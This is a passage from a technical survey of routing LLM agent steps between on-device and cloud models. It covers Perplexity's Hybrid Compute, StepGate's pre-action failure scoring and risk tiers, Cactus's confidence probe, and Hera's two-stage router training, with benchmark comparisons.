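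The trigger is the sensitivity of the data. Before anything goes to the cloud, a classifier on the Mac looks for private information, and the user decides whether to share what it finds. The model card for Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking* describes a classifier with about 600 million parameters that marks nine kinds of personal data, such as names, account numbers and passwords, and scores the sensitivity of the whole conversation. The classifier doesn't assess whether the agent is making progress. According to Perplexity's website, quoted by Hall in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded 'hybrid compute' AI feature for Mac*, the system replaces names, addresses and account numbers with stand-ins and restores them when the answer returns, much as PAAC does.

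Hybrid Compute therefore gives private steps to a weaker model, even if they are difficult, whereas StepWise escalates difficult steps to a stronger one. In Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*, Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac engineering, was asked whether the company had compared the results with those of a fully cloud-based system. He gave no figures but said that the cloud system's output would almost always be better.

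Perplexity also offers a local compute mode, which starts on the user's hardware and moves up to cloud models only with permission, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026). This is closer to escalation. Asking the user is more flexible than MAI-UI's automatic block on sensitive data, but the user still has to choose between a weaker model and sharing the data. Stand-ins can help when only the names and numbers are private, but not when the whole document is confidential.

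## How StepGate judges an action before it is executed

EcoAgent and PAAC check each step after it has happened, which is too late if the step sent an email or deleted a file. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes StepGate, an October 2026 system that checks each action before executing it. The device model proposes an action, and a small classifier estimates the chance that it will fail. StepGate then decides whether to execute the action, try again on the device or escalate to the cloud model.

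StepGate estimates the quality of a single proposed action, unlike StepWise's stuck monitor, which checks for problems over several steps. The actions are tool calls rather than taps on a screen. A tool call names a function and supplies its arguments, for example a calendar search function and a date.

### Six signals and one score

The classifier combines six kinds of evidence:

- Token uncertainty is low when the device model gave a high probability to each piece of text in its call.
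- Tool margin is the gap between the chosen tool and the next most likely one.
- Format validity covers whether the call can be read by the software, includes the required arguments and uses the right types of value.
- Agreement between samples shows whether the device model proposes the same call when it tries several times with some randomness.
- Recent history includes earlier tool errors, repeated actions and empty or ambiguous results.
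- Risk reflects whether the call only reads data or changes something, and how serious the change is.

In the simplest version, logistic regression, the classifier adds up the signals and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here q is the estimated chance of failure, each x is a signal, and each w is its weight. Training sets the weights and the constant b, using device-model calls that a benchmark has marked correct or incorrect.

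StepGate compares the score with two thresholds. It executes the call if the score is at or below the lower threshold and escalates if the score is at or above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the device model proposes several more calls, and StepGate updates the score according to how well they agree. If the score is still below the upper threshold, the device model may revise its call once. Extra samples take time and energy on a phone, so StepGate uses them only when the first score falls between the thresholds.

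Risk also lowers the thresholds. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose escalation costs c, a wrong action costs H, and the cloud model would prevent a share r of the device model's failures. Escalation is worthwhile when

q × r × H > c

If the consequences of a wrong action become ten times as bad, escalation is worthwhile at a tenth of the failure probability. In the experiments, Younesi instead sets the thresholds using separate validation tasks, aiming to send about 30% of steps to the cloud.

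### A calendar request and its four risk tiers

StepGate assigns each call to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Meaning | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Only reads data | Search for events |
| R1 | Makes a small change that is easy to reverse | Add a private event |
| R2 | Is visible to others, or affects money or privacy | Move a meeting and notify the attendees |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Delete a recurring event |

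The tier depends on the arguments as well as the tool. Adding a private event is R1, but adding one that sends invitations to a client would be R2.

Suppose a user says, "Move Tuesday's budget meeting with Dana to a free slot on Wednesday morning." For illustration, let the thresholds be 0.20 and 0.60 for R0 and R1 calls, and 0.10 and 0.40 for riskier calls.

1. The device model proposes a search for budget meetings on Tuesday. This is an R0 call with a score of 0.04, so the system executes it. The search returns two meetings.
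2. The device model proposes a search for free time on Wednesday but leaves out the end of the morning. The score is 0.32, so the system asks for more samples. Most of them include an end time. The device model adds one, the score falls to 0.08, and the search finds a slot at 10:00.
3. The device model proposes moving one of the two meetings and notifying its attendees. The score is 0.45 because the device model was almost equally likely to choose the other meeting. An R0 call with this score would get a local retry, but this one is R2, so the system escalates.

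The cloud model receives a handoff context instead of the whole history. This context contains the current subgoal, the format of the relevant tool, a short summary of the situation, the proposed call, its uncertainty and risk, and any earlier results the cloud model needs. In this example, those results would be the details of the two meetings and the free slot. The rest of the calendar stays on the device. Only the other meeting includes Dana, so the cloud model returns a corrected call. The system checks this call against the tool's format and the app's rules, executes it, and gives control back to the device model.

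A low score never counts as permission. The app's rules can still require the user to confirm a call, whichever model proposed it.

It is hard to tell from Younesi's results how much the shorter context saves. In a test of single calls, StepGate used 134.5 cloud tokens per task, compared with 475 when the cloud model handled everything. But StepGate escalated only 30.8% of the tasks, which works out at about 437 tokens per escalation, so almost all the saving came from calling the cloud less often. Younesi gives no separate results for full and reduced handoff contexts, so the effect of the shorter context on success is also unknown.

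### Calibration and AUROC

A score is calibrated if it matches how often failures happen. Among calls with a score of 0.3, about 30% should fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is calculated by grouping predictions with similar scores, finding the gap between each group's average score and its actual failure rate, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

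AUROC instead measures how reliably the failure score ranks bad calls above good ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every call gets the same score, good or bad.

Younesi found something similar when removing signals from StepGate. The device model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the test used 52 single-call tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-calling benchmark.

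| Signals used | Success | Cloud share | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 82.7% | 30.8% | 0.829 | 0.212 |
| Just token uncertainty | 76.9% | 28.8% | 0.565 | 0.078 |
| Without agreement between samples | 82.7% | 28.8% | 0.832 | 0.231 |
| Without format and arguments | 82.7% | 30.8% | 0.829 | 0.241 |
| Without risk, at the same cloud share | 82.7% | 30.8% | 0.886 | 0.119 |

Token uncertainty alone had the best calibration and the worst ranking. The full classifier ranked calls much better, but its estimates were off by about 21 percentage points on average. This error matters less when the developer chooses thresholds by trying them on similar tasks, because, as Ye and colleagues point out, rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the ranking intact. It matters more if the developer sets thresholds from estimated costs, or if users' tasks differ from the validation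 tasks.

The AUROC of 0.565 for token uncertainty is only slightly better than guessing, but the device model failed just 17 of the 52 tasks, so chance alone could shift the figure by more than 0.1. Ye and colleagues tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on a much larger set of BFCL calls and found an average AUROC of 0.76 for a similar signal.

Part of the difference may come from how each method combines uncertainty across tokens. In function calls, models gave their tokens an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. Even in a wrong call, only a few tokens may be uncertain. Ye and colleagues' best basic method adds up the uncertainty of all the tokens. When they averaged it instead, AUROC fell to 0.71. StepGate adjusts for length, which can dilute an uncertain argument among many routine symbols.

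They also found no clear advantage in measuring how much several samples varied. Models were often so confident in a wrong call that every sample repeated it. This fits Younesi's finding that removing agreement between samples left StepGate's success unchanged. Because every sample uses battery power on a phone, these results are a good reason to test whether the extra samples help at all.

Ranking calls by uncertainty can still prevent many mistakes. When Ye and colleagues withheld the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty, accuracy among the rest rose from 79% to 86% on BFCL's hardest group of single-turn tasks. Asking agents to state their confidence looks less promising, because in Lin and colleagues' experiments it didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

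The benefit of the risk signals is unproven. At the same cloud share, StepGate completed 43 of the 52 tasks with or without them. It executed two wrong calls in tier R2 or above with the signals and three without them. AUROC was higher without them, which may be due to chance or overfitting. Another reason to keep risk out of the classifier is that how likely a call is to fail is separate from how much harm it would do. Risk can lower the thresholds without being part of the failure estimate.

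### The test on whole tasks

Younesi then tested StepGate on 100 tasks that required an average of 4.1 steps and at most 8. The agent had 20 tools for calendars, email, files and search. The device model was again Qwen2.5-1.5B. The "cloud" model was Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

The key comparison is random escalation, which sends each action to the cloud model with a fixed probability, regardless of what the action is. The per-task router chooses one model based on the initial request and uses it for the whole task. Self-consistency generates five proposals with the device model at every step and escalates when they differ too much in which tool to use.

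| Method | Tasks completed | Correct actions | Cloud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device model alone | 48% | 70.5% | 0% |
| One choice per task | 57% | 77.1% | 30% |
| Random escalation | 60% | 78.2% | 30% |
| Self-consistency | 66% | 82.6% | 38% |
| StepGate | 69% | 84.0% | 30% |
| Cloud model alone | 82% | 91.0% | 100% |

StepGate closed about 62% of the gap between the device model and the cloud model. It completed 55 of the 100 tasks with a mix of local and cloud actions. However, random escalation also improved on the device model by 12 points, so more than half of StepGate's 21-point gain could come just from using a better model for 30% of the steps.

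StepGate beat random escalation by 9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.8. The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that StepGate chooses steps better than chance. Judging by the interval's width, a test would need about 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 9-point lead. StepGate's 3-point lead over self-consistency is also uncertain, although it used fewer cloud actions.

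The evidence is stronger against the per-task router, which StepGate led by 12 points, with an interval from 2 to 22. But the router's choices were apparently no better than chance. Sending a random 30% of tasks to the cloud model from the start would complete about 58% of all tasks, slightly more than the router's 57%. The result therefore doesn't rule out a better way to choose once per task.

Simple baselines like these are necessary because elaborate routers often fail to beat them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 examples and found that several recent ones, including commercial routers, couldn't reliably outperform a simple baseline. For agents, *RSI-Router* (2026) uses two baselines that choose a model at random, one for each task and the other for each step. Using both helps separate the benefit of switching during a task from the benefit of switching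 at the right moment.

A score for one step doesn't directly predict success on the whole task. If StepGate's 84% rate of correct actions applied independently to each step, about 50% of four-step tasks would succeed. The actual figure was 69%, perhaps because errors cluster, agents recover from some of them and the tasks vary in length.

Lin and colleagues prove the general point with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both. Multiplying the scores gives an estimate of 25% for the whole task, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

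### How much a larger device model leaves to gain

In the single-call test, Younesi also tried device models of other sizes. The 7-billion-parameter cloud model alone completed 92.3% of the tasks.

| Device model | Alone | With StepGate | Cloud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 55.8% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 67.3% | 82.7% | 30.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 88.5% | 90.4% | 26.9% |

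The 3-billion-parameter model completed only two fewer tasks than the cloud model, so even perfect escalation would have improved the results very little. With a target of sending half the steps to the cloud, StepGate completed 90.4% of tasks and random escalation completed 90.8%. The classifier had its highest AUROC, 0.899, with this device model, but accurate warnings were of little use because the cloud model could correct so few of the failures.

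A stronger cloud model might leave more room for improvement. StepGate's cloud model has 7 billion parameters, which makes it smaller than EvoCUA-8B, a device model in StepWise's experiments. All the models come from one family, so they may make similar mistakes, and the whole-task test used scripted results instead of live apps. The experiment therefore shows how StepGate behaves with two small models in a controlled setting, but it is weak evidence of how StepGate would behave on a phone connected to a leading cloud model.

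### When an action can't be undone

In Yu, Ma and colleagues' cooking games, escalation came too late to save 17 tasks because the device model had already taken an irreversible action. A check before each action could prevent such losses. In the single-call test, StepGate executed a wrong call in tier R2 or above in 2 of 52 tasks, while the device model alone did so in 8. This is encouraging, but the test included no R3 calls. The whole-task test included them, but Younesi doesn't report its results by tier.

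Checking first also helps with actions that fail without an error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested ways for coding agents to specify an edit. Edits that used line numbers silently damaged the file in 99.1% of cases when the file had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently damaged the file, provided the software refused unclear matches. When it refused one, the agent received an error it could act on. Similarly, a call to delete a contact on a phone could include the contact's name as well as its position in the list, so that the app can refuse the call if the two don't match.

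Whether an action can be undone isn't always obvious. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for complete reversal: the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Moving Dana's meeting back to Tuesday would restore the calendar, but Dana may already have rearranged the day. Restoring a saved copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work.

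Assigning tiers takes judgement too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools on a similar five-level scale. When one of them reviewed 148 of these ratings with help from an AI model, he or she left only 75 unchanged and raised most of the others. Tools can also carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but levels based on these labels differed from the draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. StepGate treats such labels as hints and relies on the developer's rules.

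Escalation alone doesn't make a dangerous call safe, because the cloud model can be wrong. When it worked alone, it too executed two wrong calls in tier R2 or above. Asking the user is safer but interrupts them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that requiring approval for every call that changes something would have triggered 1,895 requests, about 1.6 per run.

A system can also send a suspicious call back to the same agent with an explanation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) does this for calls that change data and for attempts to give up. Its checks compare the agent's proposal with written rules and the conversation so far. In telecom support tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. In airline tasks, that share rose for four agents and fell for two. The judge has 27 billion parameters,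 too many for a phone. After two revisions, the system accepts the agent's next proposal without checking it. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it is a poor rule for actions such as deleting files or sending money.

### When the call is valid but the plan is wrong

A call can be correct in form and still do the wrong thing. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must delete the contact John Smith but has selected John Appleseed by mistake. The phone now shows a prompt to confirm the deletion. Tapping the confirm button looks like the natural next step, but it would delete the wrong contact.

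Most of StepGate's signals would miss this mistake. The device model may be confident, the format is valid, and no errors or repeated actions appear. New samples would probably agree with the original action because they all start from the same mistaken history. The risk tier could still trigger escalation, since deletion is R3. But if the handoff context gives the subgoal only as "confirm the deletion", the cloud model may approve the deletion. The context needs to include the user's original instruction and the name of the selected contact, even if that means sending more private data.

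The example also shows why StepGate's method is harder to use with GUI agents. A tool call to delete a contact reveals what it will do, but a tap is only a pair of coordinates, and almost any pair is valid. To assign a risk tier, the system would first have to read the screen and determine what the button does.

A check on one action also can't easily detect drift across steps. Althoubi states this limit for pre-action checks in software, which can confirm that an edit will go where the agent intended but not that the edit is a good idea. StepGate could be combined with StepWise's milestone check, but that check would still run after the action.

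### Cactus Hybrid: confidence from inside the model

Cactus, a developer of software for running AI on devices, offers a simpler way to obtain a score. Its cactus-hybrid release adds a probe, a small network with about 65,000 parameters, to Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a model for phones and laptops. The probe reads the model's internal activations and estimates the chance that the model's answer is wrong. If confidence, defined as one minus that estimate, falls below the developer's threshold, the software sends the same prompt to a cloud model rather than reducing the context as StepGate does.

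Cactus's documentation reports that the probe's average AUROC across 12 benchmarks of questions, images and audio was 0.814, compared with 0.549 for token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each piece of text. On three speech-transcription benchmarks, token entropy was worse than guessing. The probe was not trained on audio, but it reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.88 on the four audio benchmarks.

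On most of the benchmarks Cactus reports, the system matched the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by sending 15 to 35% of queries to the cloud. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it needed to send 45 to 55%. It isn't clear which cloud model answered those queries. Cactus's documentation lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its product page lists Flash-Lite. The difference matters because a stronger model would normally make it easier to match Flash-Lite.

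These figures are for the model at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing it to 4 bits, which saves memory on a phone, usually raised the share of cloud queries by 5 to 10 points. On MMLU-Pro, the share rose to about 90%, the compressed model answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and the probe's AUROC fell towards 0.5, which is chance level. A probe of this kind may stop working when the device model is least accurate.

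The documentation includes no tests of tool calls or agents, so the probe's AUROC can't be compared directly with StepGate's. LEASH also reads a model's activations, and its step-by-step scores for computer-use agents were only slightly better than guessing. In *Show HN*, the developers' launch post on the forum Hacker News, HenryNdubuaku recommends choosing between the device and the cloud once per task instead of at each step. According to the post, the probe scores only the first 1,024 tokens of a response, so it could miss an error near the end of a long one.

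## How Hera learns which steps need the cloud

Hera, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in May, chooses between the device model and the cloud model before each step, whereas StepGate judges an action that the device model has already proposed. A small language model called the router makes this choice after reading the state of the task. The router learns from training runs which states the device model tends to handle badly. Hera has no monitor that looks for loops, drift or other signs of failure.

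### One choice per step

The router is a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 494 million parameters, that outputs a probability instead of text. It takes as input the user's instruction, the current observation and the recent history. If it selects the cloud model, that model takes one step and then the router selects again, so Hera needs no separate rule for returning control to the device model. The cloud model receives the same prompt that the device model would have received, with no warning that anything has gone wrong.

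In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent has to cool a wine bottle and put it on the dining table. At step 1, both models would search the same cabinet, and the router picks the device model. At step 19, the agent is at a table with a wine bottle on it. The router picks the cloud model, which takes the bottle. When the researchers asked the device model what it would have done, it answered that there was no bottle on the table and chose to go to another cabinet. At step 24, the bottle is cold, both models would put it on the table, and the router picks the device model again.

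Hera chooses between the models before the device model proposes an action, so the phone never spends time on a proposal it then discards. FrugalGPT, which waits for the device model's answer before deciding whether to escalate, took almost twice as long per ALFWorld task as Hera. But Hera's router can't use the device model's uncertainty about its own proposal, which is one of StepGate's signals, and has to estimate the difficulty from the state alone.

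### Stage one: learning from disagreement

Zhang, Hu and colleagues train the router in two stages. The first produces a label for each step by comparing the two models:

1. Both models attempt each training task. The researchers keep the tasks on which the cloud model does much better, which are mostly tasks that only the cloud model completes.
2. They replay the cloud model's run. At each step, they show the device model the same state and ask for its action.
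3. If the two actions are identical, the label is "device". If they differ, the label is "cloud".
4. The router learns to predict these labels.

In symbols, the label is

yₜ = 1 if aₜ(device) ≠ aₜ(cloud), and 0 otherwise

where 1 means that the step should go to the cloud. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two values the wrong way round, so anyone rebuilding the system should follow the main text.

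The label is imperfect because two different actions can both be right. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one task was to find a black polo shirt under $40. Both models first searched for a men's black polo with short sleeves and buttons, but worded the search differently. An exact comparison would label this step "cloud", although the device model's search was fine.

Something similar happened in AppWorld, where the agent acts by writing Python code. The task was to skip songs on Spotify until reaching one the user had downloaded. The device model began by listing Spotify's functions, while the cloud model listed all the apps. Both choices are sensible, but the device model's is more direct. After both stages of training, the router chose the device model for each of these two steps.

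The trained router predicted the stage-one labels with roughly 60 to 80% accuracy. A router that always chose the cloud would score near the bottom of that range, because about 61 to 65% of the replayed steps on ALFWorld and WebShop were disagreements.

*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) describes a way to clean up such labels by also measuring how often the strong model disagrees with itself and correcting for this. If the two models word a search differently 80% of the time, but the strong model's own wording changes 75% of the time, most of the disagreement is just variation in wording. On WebShop, this correction worked significantly better than raw disagreement. It made little difference on BFCL, where the strong model itself performed poorly.

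Another weakness of replay is that it covers only states on the cloud model's own path, so it gives the router no examples of the situations that the device model's actions lead to. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* addresses this by repeatedly collecting new training data from runs that use both models.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, train a router without comparing actions. For a hard task, they run the agent many times, using the large model for different proportions of randomly chosen steps, and train the router to copy the cheapest successful run. If the small model can usually complete a task, or neither model can, the router learns to stay with the small model. This router chooses a model at every step and appeared three months before Hera, which weakens the claim that Hera was the first step-level coordinator.

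### Stage two: learning from outcomes

In the second stage, the router controls complete runs and learns from their results. For each training task:

1. The agent makes eight attempts from the same starting state. The router's choices are partly random, so different attempts try different models in the same state.
2. The training program groups identical states from all eight attempts.
3. For each state, it calculates the average return, or final reward, of the attempts that used the device model there, and does the same for the cloud model. It also counts how many cloud calls followed on average, including any call at the current step.
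4. If one model's average return is higher by more than a margin ε, that model becomes the label. Otherwise, the label is the choice that led to fewer cloud calls.
5. The router trains on the new labels, and the cycle starts again.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues set ε to 0.05. Here are three invented states from the wine bottle task, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| State | Visits (device / cloud) | Average return (device / cloud) | Cloud calls from here (device / cloud) | Label |
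|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 4 / 4 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 4.5 / 5.5 | Device |
| At the table with the bottle | 4 / 4 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 3.0 / 4.0 | Cloud |
| At a closed cabinet | 10 / 13 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 3.8 / 4.6 | Device |

At the start, the returns are equal, so the label is "device", the cheaper choice. At the table, the cloud model's average is 0.50 higher, so the extra call is worth making. At the cabinet, its average is only 0.04 higher, which is within the margin, so the label is "device".

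This method can correct the misleading labels from stage one. If a differently worded search leads to success just as often, the second stage will favour the device model. It can also teach the router to call the cloud model before the device model does irreversible damage, because the device model's average return will be low in states where it often ruins the task.

The labels are noisy, however, because each one rests on only a few attempts. Suppose the choice of model at the table made no difference and every attempt had an even chance of success. With four attempts per model, the two success rates would still differ by at least 0.50 about 29% of the time. Training on many states should average out some of this noise.

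The 0.05 margin also matters less than it seems to for states that each attempt visits once. With eight attempts and returns of 0 or 1, two unequal averages must differ by at least 1/15, or about 0.067, which is more than the margin. A smaller difference can arise only if the agent returns to a state several times, as at the cabinet, or if the task gives partial credit.

Even so, changing ε had a large effect in the experiments. On ALFWorld, removing the margin raised success from 86.1% to 92.6% but also raised cloud calls per task from 5.3 to 11.7. A margin of 0.3 cut the calls to 2.4 and success to 65.7%. A developer could therefore adjust ε to trade some success for a lower cloud bill, although each new setting requires another round of training.

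### Results on three benchmarks

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B as the device model and Qwen-Max as the cloud model. The comparison included four earlier routers built for single questions. One of these, Eagle, picks the model that did best on similar past questions. Each cell shows the success rate, the cloud fee per task and the time per task, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld |
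|---|---|---|---|
| Device model alone | 48.6%, $0, 123 s | 3.8%, $0, 62 s | 0.6%, $0, 144 s |
| Cloud model alone | 90.9%, $0.0117, 174 s | 35.6%, $0.0147, 182 s | 22.6%, $0.0438, 333 s |
| Random, half the steps | 79.1%, $0.0089, 170 s | 27.6%, $0.0083, 108 s | 5.4%, $0.0225, 393 s |
| Eagle | 80.3%, $0.0085, 179 s | 26.6%, $0.0080, 117 s | 9.8%, $0.0182, 317 s |
| Hybrid LLM | 79.3%, $0.0079, 130 s | 29.1%, $0.0077, 109 s | 16.2%, $0.0369, 302 s |
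| RouteLLM | 83.6%, $0.0090, 157 s | 31.1%, $0.0072, 155 s | 17.6%, $0.0313, 266 s |
| FrugalGPT | 83.7%, $0.0087, 204 s | 31.8%, $0.0121, 126 s | 18.5%, $0.0375, 360 s |
| Hera | 86.1%, $0.0040, 106 s | 34.1%, $0.0081, 112 s | 19.7%, $0.0313, 286 s |

On average across the three benchmarks, Hera kept 92.5% of the cloud model's success rate with a cloud share of 46.3%. It closed 89% of the gap between the two models on ALFWorld, 95% on WebShop and 87% on AppWorld.

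Hera's advantage was largest on ALFWorld, where it had the highest success rate of any combined system and cost about half as much as the cheapest of the four earlier routers. It was also faster than the device model alone, probably because the device model's failed runs were long. Hera's advantage was smaller on the other two benchmarks. RouteLLM cost less than Hera on WebShop, and on AppWorld it cost the same and finished sooner. Hera's lead of 2.1 percentage points over RouteLLM on AppWorld is also small compared with the variation between runs.

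Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the earlier routers at every step too, so the table doesn't show how well they would do if they chose only once per task. By a rough estimate, if randomly chosen tasks were sent to the cloud from the start, enough to match Hera's bill, about 63% of ALFWorld tasks, 21% of WebShop tasks and 16% of AppWorld tasks would be completed. Hera does much better on ALFWorld and WebShop, but only about three percentage points better on AppWorld.

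Switching models at random within a task can work worse than choosing one model for the whole task. On AppWorld, sending a random half of the steps to the cloud model completed 5.4% of tasks, but the same amount of cloud use on randomly chosen whole tasks would complete about 12%. The device model almost never completes an AppWorld task alone, so a few of its steps may be enough to make a run fail.

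### What each stage contributed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also trained the router with only one of the two stages. This table shows success rates and cloud calls per task:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, half the steps | 79.1%, 14.5 calls | 27.6%, 7.8 calls | 5.4%, 14.6 calls |
| Stage one only | 79.9%, 10.6 calls | 31.1%, 8.2 calls | 9.2%, 15.1 calls |
| Stage two only | 83.3%, 9.3 calls | 29.9%, 7.2 calls | 14.3%, 17.3 calls |
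| Both stages | 86.1%, 5.3 calls | 34.1%, 5.1 calls | 19.7%, 15.7 calls |

Learning from outcomes alone led to more success than learning from disagreement alone on ALFWorld and AppWorld. Combining the two worked best everywhere, which suggests that disagreement is a useful starting point even though many of its labels are wrong.

Making fewer cloud calls didn't always save money. On WebShop, Hera made about a third fewer calls than random switching but spent almost the same amount, so each call cost about 50% more. This may be because Hera called the cloud later in the task, when there was a longer history to send. Its training counts the number of calls but not their length, so it doesn't favor cheap early calls over expensive late ones.

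### Could a router need the cloud for fewer than 25% of steps?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that an ideal router could match the cloud model's success rate while using that model for fewer than 25% of steps. As evidence, they replayed tasks that only the cloud model had completed and found that the device model chose the same action in 34.9% of steps on ALFWorld and 39.3% on WebShop. If all the remaining steps went to the cloud, the cloud share on those tasks would be 65% and 61%.

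They don't explain how they got from these figures to 25%, but an average over all tasks gives a similar result. An ideal router would call the cloud only on tasks that the cloud model can complete and the device model can't. On ALFWorld, the two models' success rates differ by 42.3 percentage points. If 42.3% of tasks need help, and 65.1% of the steps in those tasks go to the cloud, then about 28% of all steps do. The same calculation gives 19% on WebShop, and the average of the two is 23%.

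If this is the reasoning, the router would need information before the first step about which tasks the device model will fail. The figure on WebShop is also low because the cloud model fails almost two-thirds of the tasks, and the ideal router would save money by abandoning those at once. No real router has this information in advance. Younesi likewise treats a router given advance information about which local actions will fail only as an unattainable upper bound.

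The true minimum could still be below 25%, because many of the steps on which the models disagree don't need the cloud, but Hera's results don't reach that level. The versions trained without a margin matched the cloud model's success rate with an average of 15.2 cloud calls per task on WebShop and 11.7 on ALFWorld. WebShop tasks end after 20 steps, so the cloud handled at least 76% of steps there. On ALFWorld, the cloud's share would be under 25% only if the average run lasted more than 46 of the 50 steps allowed.

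Evidence from coding tasks points to a figure nearer 40%. In *EdgeWise*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a random 40% of the steps and left the rest to a 9-billion-parameter model. Results varied widely depending on which steps GPT-5.5 handled, and some selections came close to the results of using it throughout. Because the best random selections were picked out afterwards, they make such results look easier to achieve than they are. Across 2,400 runs, success correlated most strongly with using the cloud model to write and edit code, but the correlation was only 0.20.

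### What the training requires

Hera's second stage works only if the same state appears in several attempts, and ALFWorld suits this well. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of grouping in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. With eight attempts per task, they found that more than 65% of the distinct states occurred more than once. They warn that noise or small differences can hide matches in more complex environments. Loop detectors that compare phone screens have the same problem.

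Grouping can also be too loose. Hera treats two ALFWorld states as identical if their observation text and allowed actions match. An agent that arrives at the table with a cold wine bottle might therefore share a group with one whose bottle is still warm. Training would then average their results, even though the two agents need different next steps.

The attempts also need the same starting point and a reliable test of success, which benchmarks provide. A developer could reset a simulated phone eight times, but not a real user's messages or bank account. Once the system is in use, nothing automatically checks whether it turned on the right alarm.

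The labels also depend on which two models are used. A better device model would agree with the cloud model more often, so a router trained on the old labels would send too many steps to the cloud. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report good results for three other pairs on ALFWorld. For example, with Llama 3.1 8B as the device model and GPT-5.4 as the cloud model, Hera completed 88.5% of tasks, compared with 28.9% for Llama alone and 93.6% for GPT-5.4 alone. They attribute these results to the training method, which suggests that they trained a new router for each pair.

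Hera is also designed for a constant, fast connection and does nothing to protect private data. Each cloud call can include the recent history, so even occasional calls may reveal much of what happened on the device. In *Empowering Edge Agents*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this exposure for a different step-by-step router on office-style tasks. With a 2-billion-parameter device model, 41% of the private details in the files reached the cloud. The share was 13% when a router chose one model for the whole task, and 87% when the cloud model did everything.

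### A 7-billion-parameter model on a desktop graphics card

Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a typical device model as having fewer than 3 billion parameters, but theirs has 7 billion. They ran it on an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card for desktop computers, at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, the parameters alone would take up about 14 gigabytes, too much for most phones.

The router added 61 milliseconds per step on this hardware, or less than 2 seconds over a 30-step task. It would be slower on a phone, but probably still manageable. If reading time scales with model size, Dong and Jiang's phone measurements imply that the router would take about a third of a second to read a 4,096-token prompt, the longest that Hera's agents use on WebShop and AppWorld. The device model would add a longer delay because it writes out its reasoning before every action.

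### Training the device model instead

A separate router seems most useful when the device model is very small. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a 2-billion-parameter model working alone scored 12.8% for task completion. It scored 40.0% with a router that chose a model at every step, but only 15.9% when it decided for itself when to call the cloud. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 52.7% and 52.9%.

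Training can improve the device model's own decisions. Shi and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model to solve coding tasks and decide when to delegate a step to a cloud model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, it completed 71.9% of tasks with help from GPT-5.5, compared with 74.2% for GPT-5.5 alone. This cut the cloud bill by 37%. They had trained it with a different cloud model, Kimi K3, so the ability to decide when to delegate can carry over to a new cloud model.

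A more basic alternative is to train the device model until it rarely needs help. Like Hera's second stage, this requires repeated attempts, recurring states and a test of success. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Hera's device model, this way. It reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and up to 75.2% on WebShop without cloud calls. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues raised these figures to 96.9% and 78.3%.

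The comparison with Hera isn't exact, because the studies set up the benchmarks differently. Before training, the same model scored 14.8% on ALFWorld in Feng and colleagues' study and 48.6% in Zhang, Hu and colleagues'. Even so, the trained device model completed more than twice as many WebShop tasks as Hera or Qwen-Max. If a developer can already run the attempts that Hera needs, training the device model first may reduce cloud use more than training a router. The router would then be useful for whatever the device model still can't do. AppWorld may be one such case, since even a 14-billion-parameter model trained by Wang, Song and colleagues completed only 27.6% of its tasks.

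## What escalation costs and when it pays

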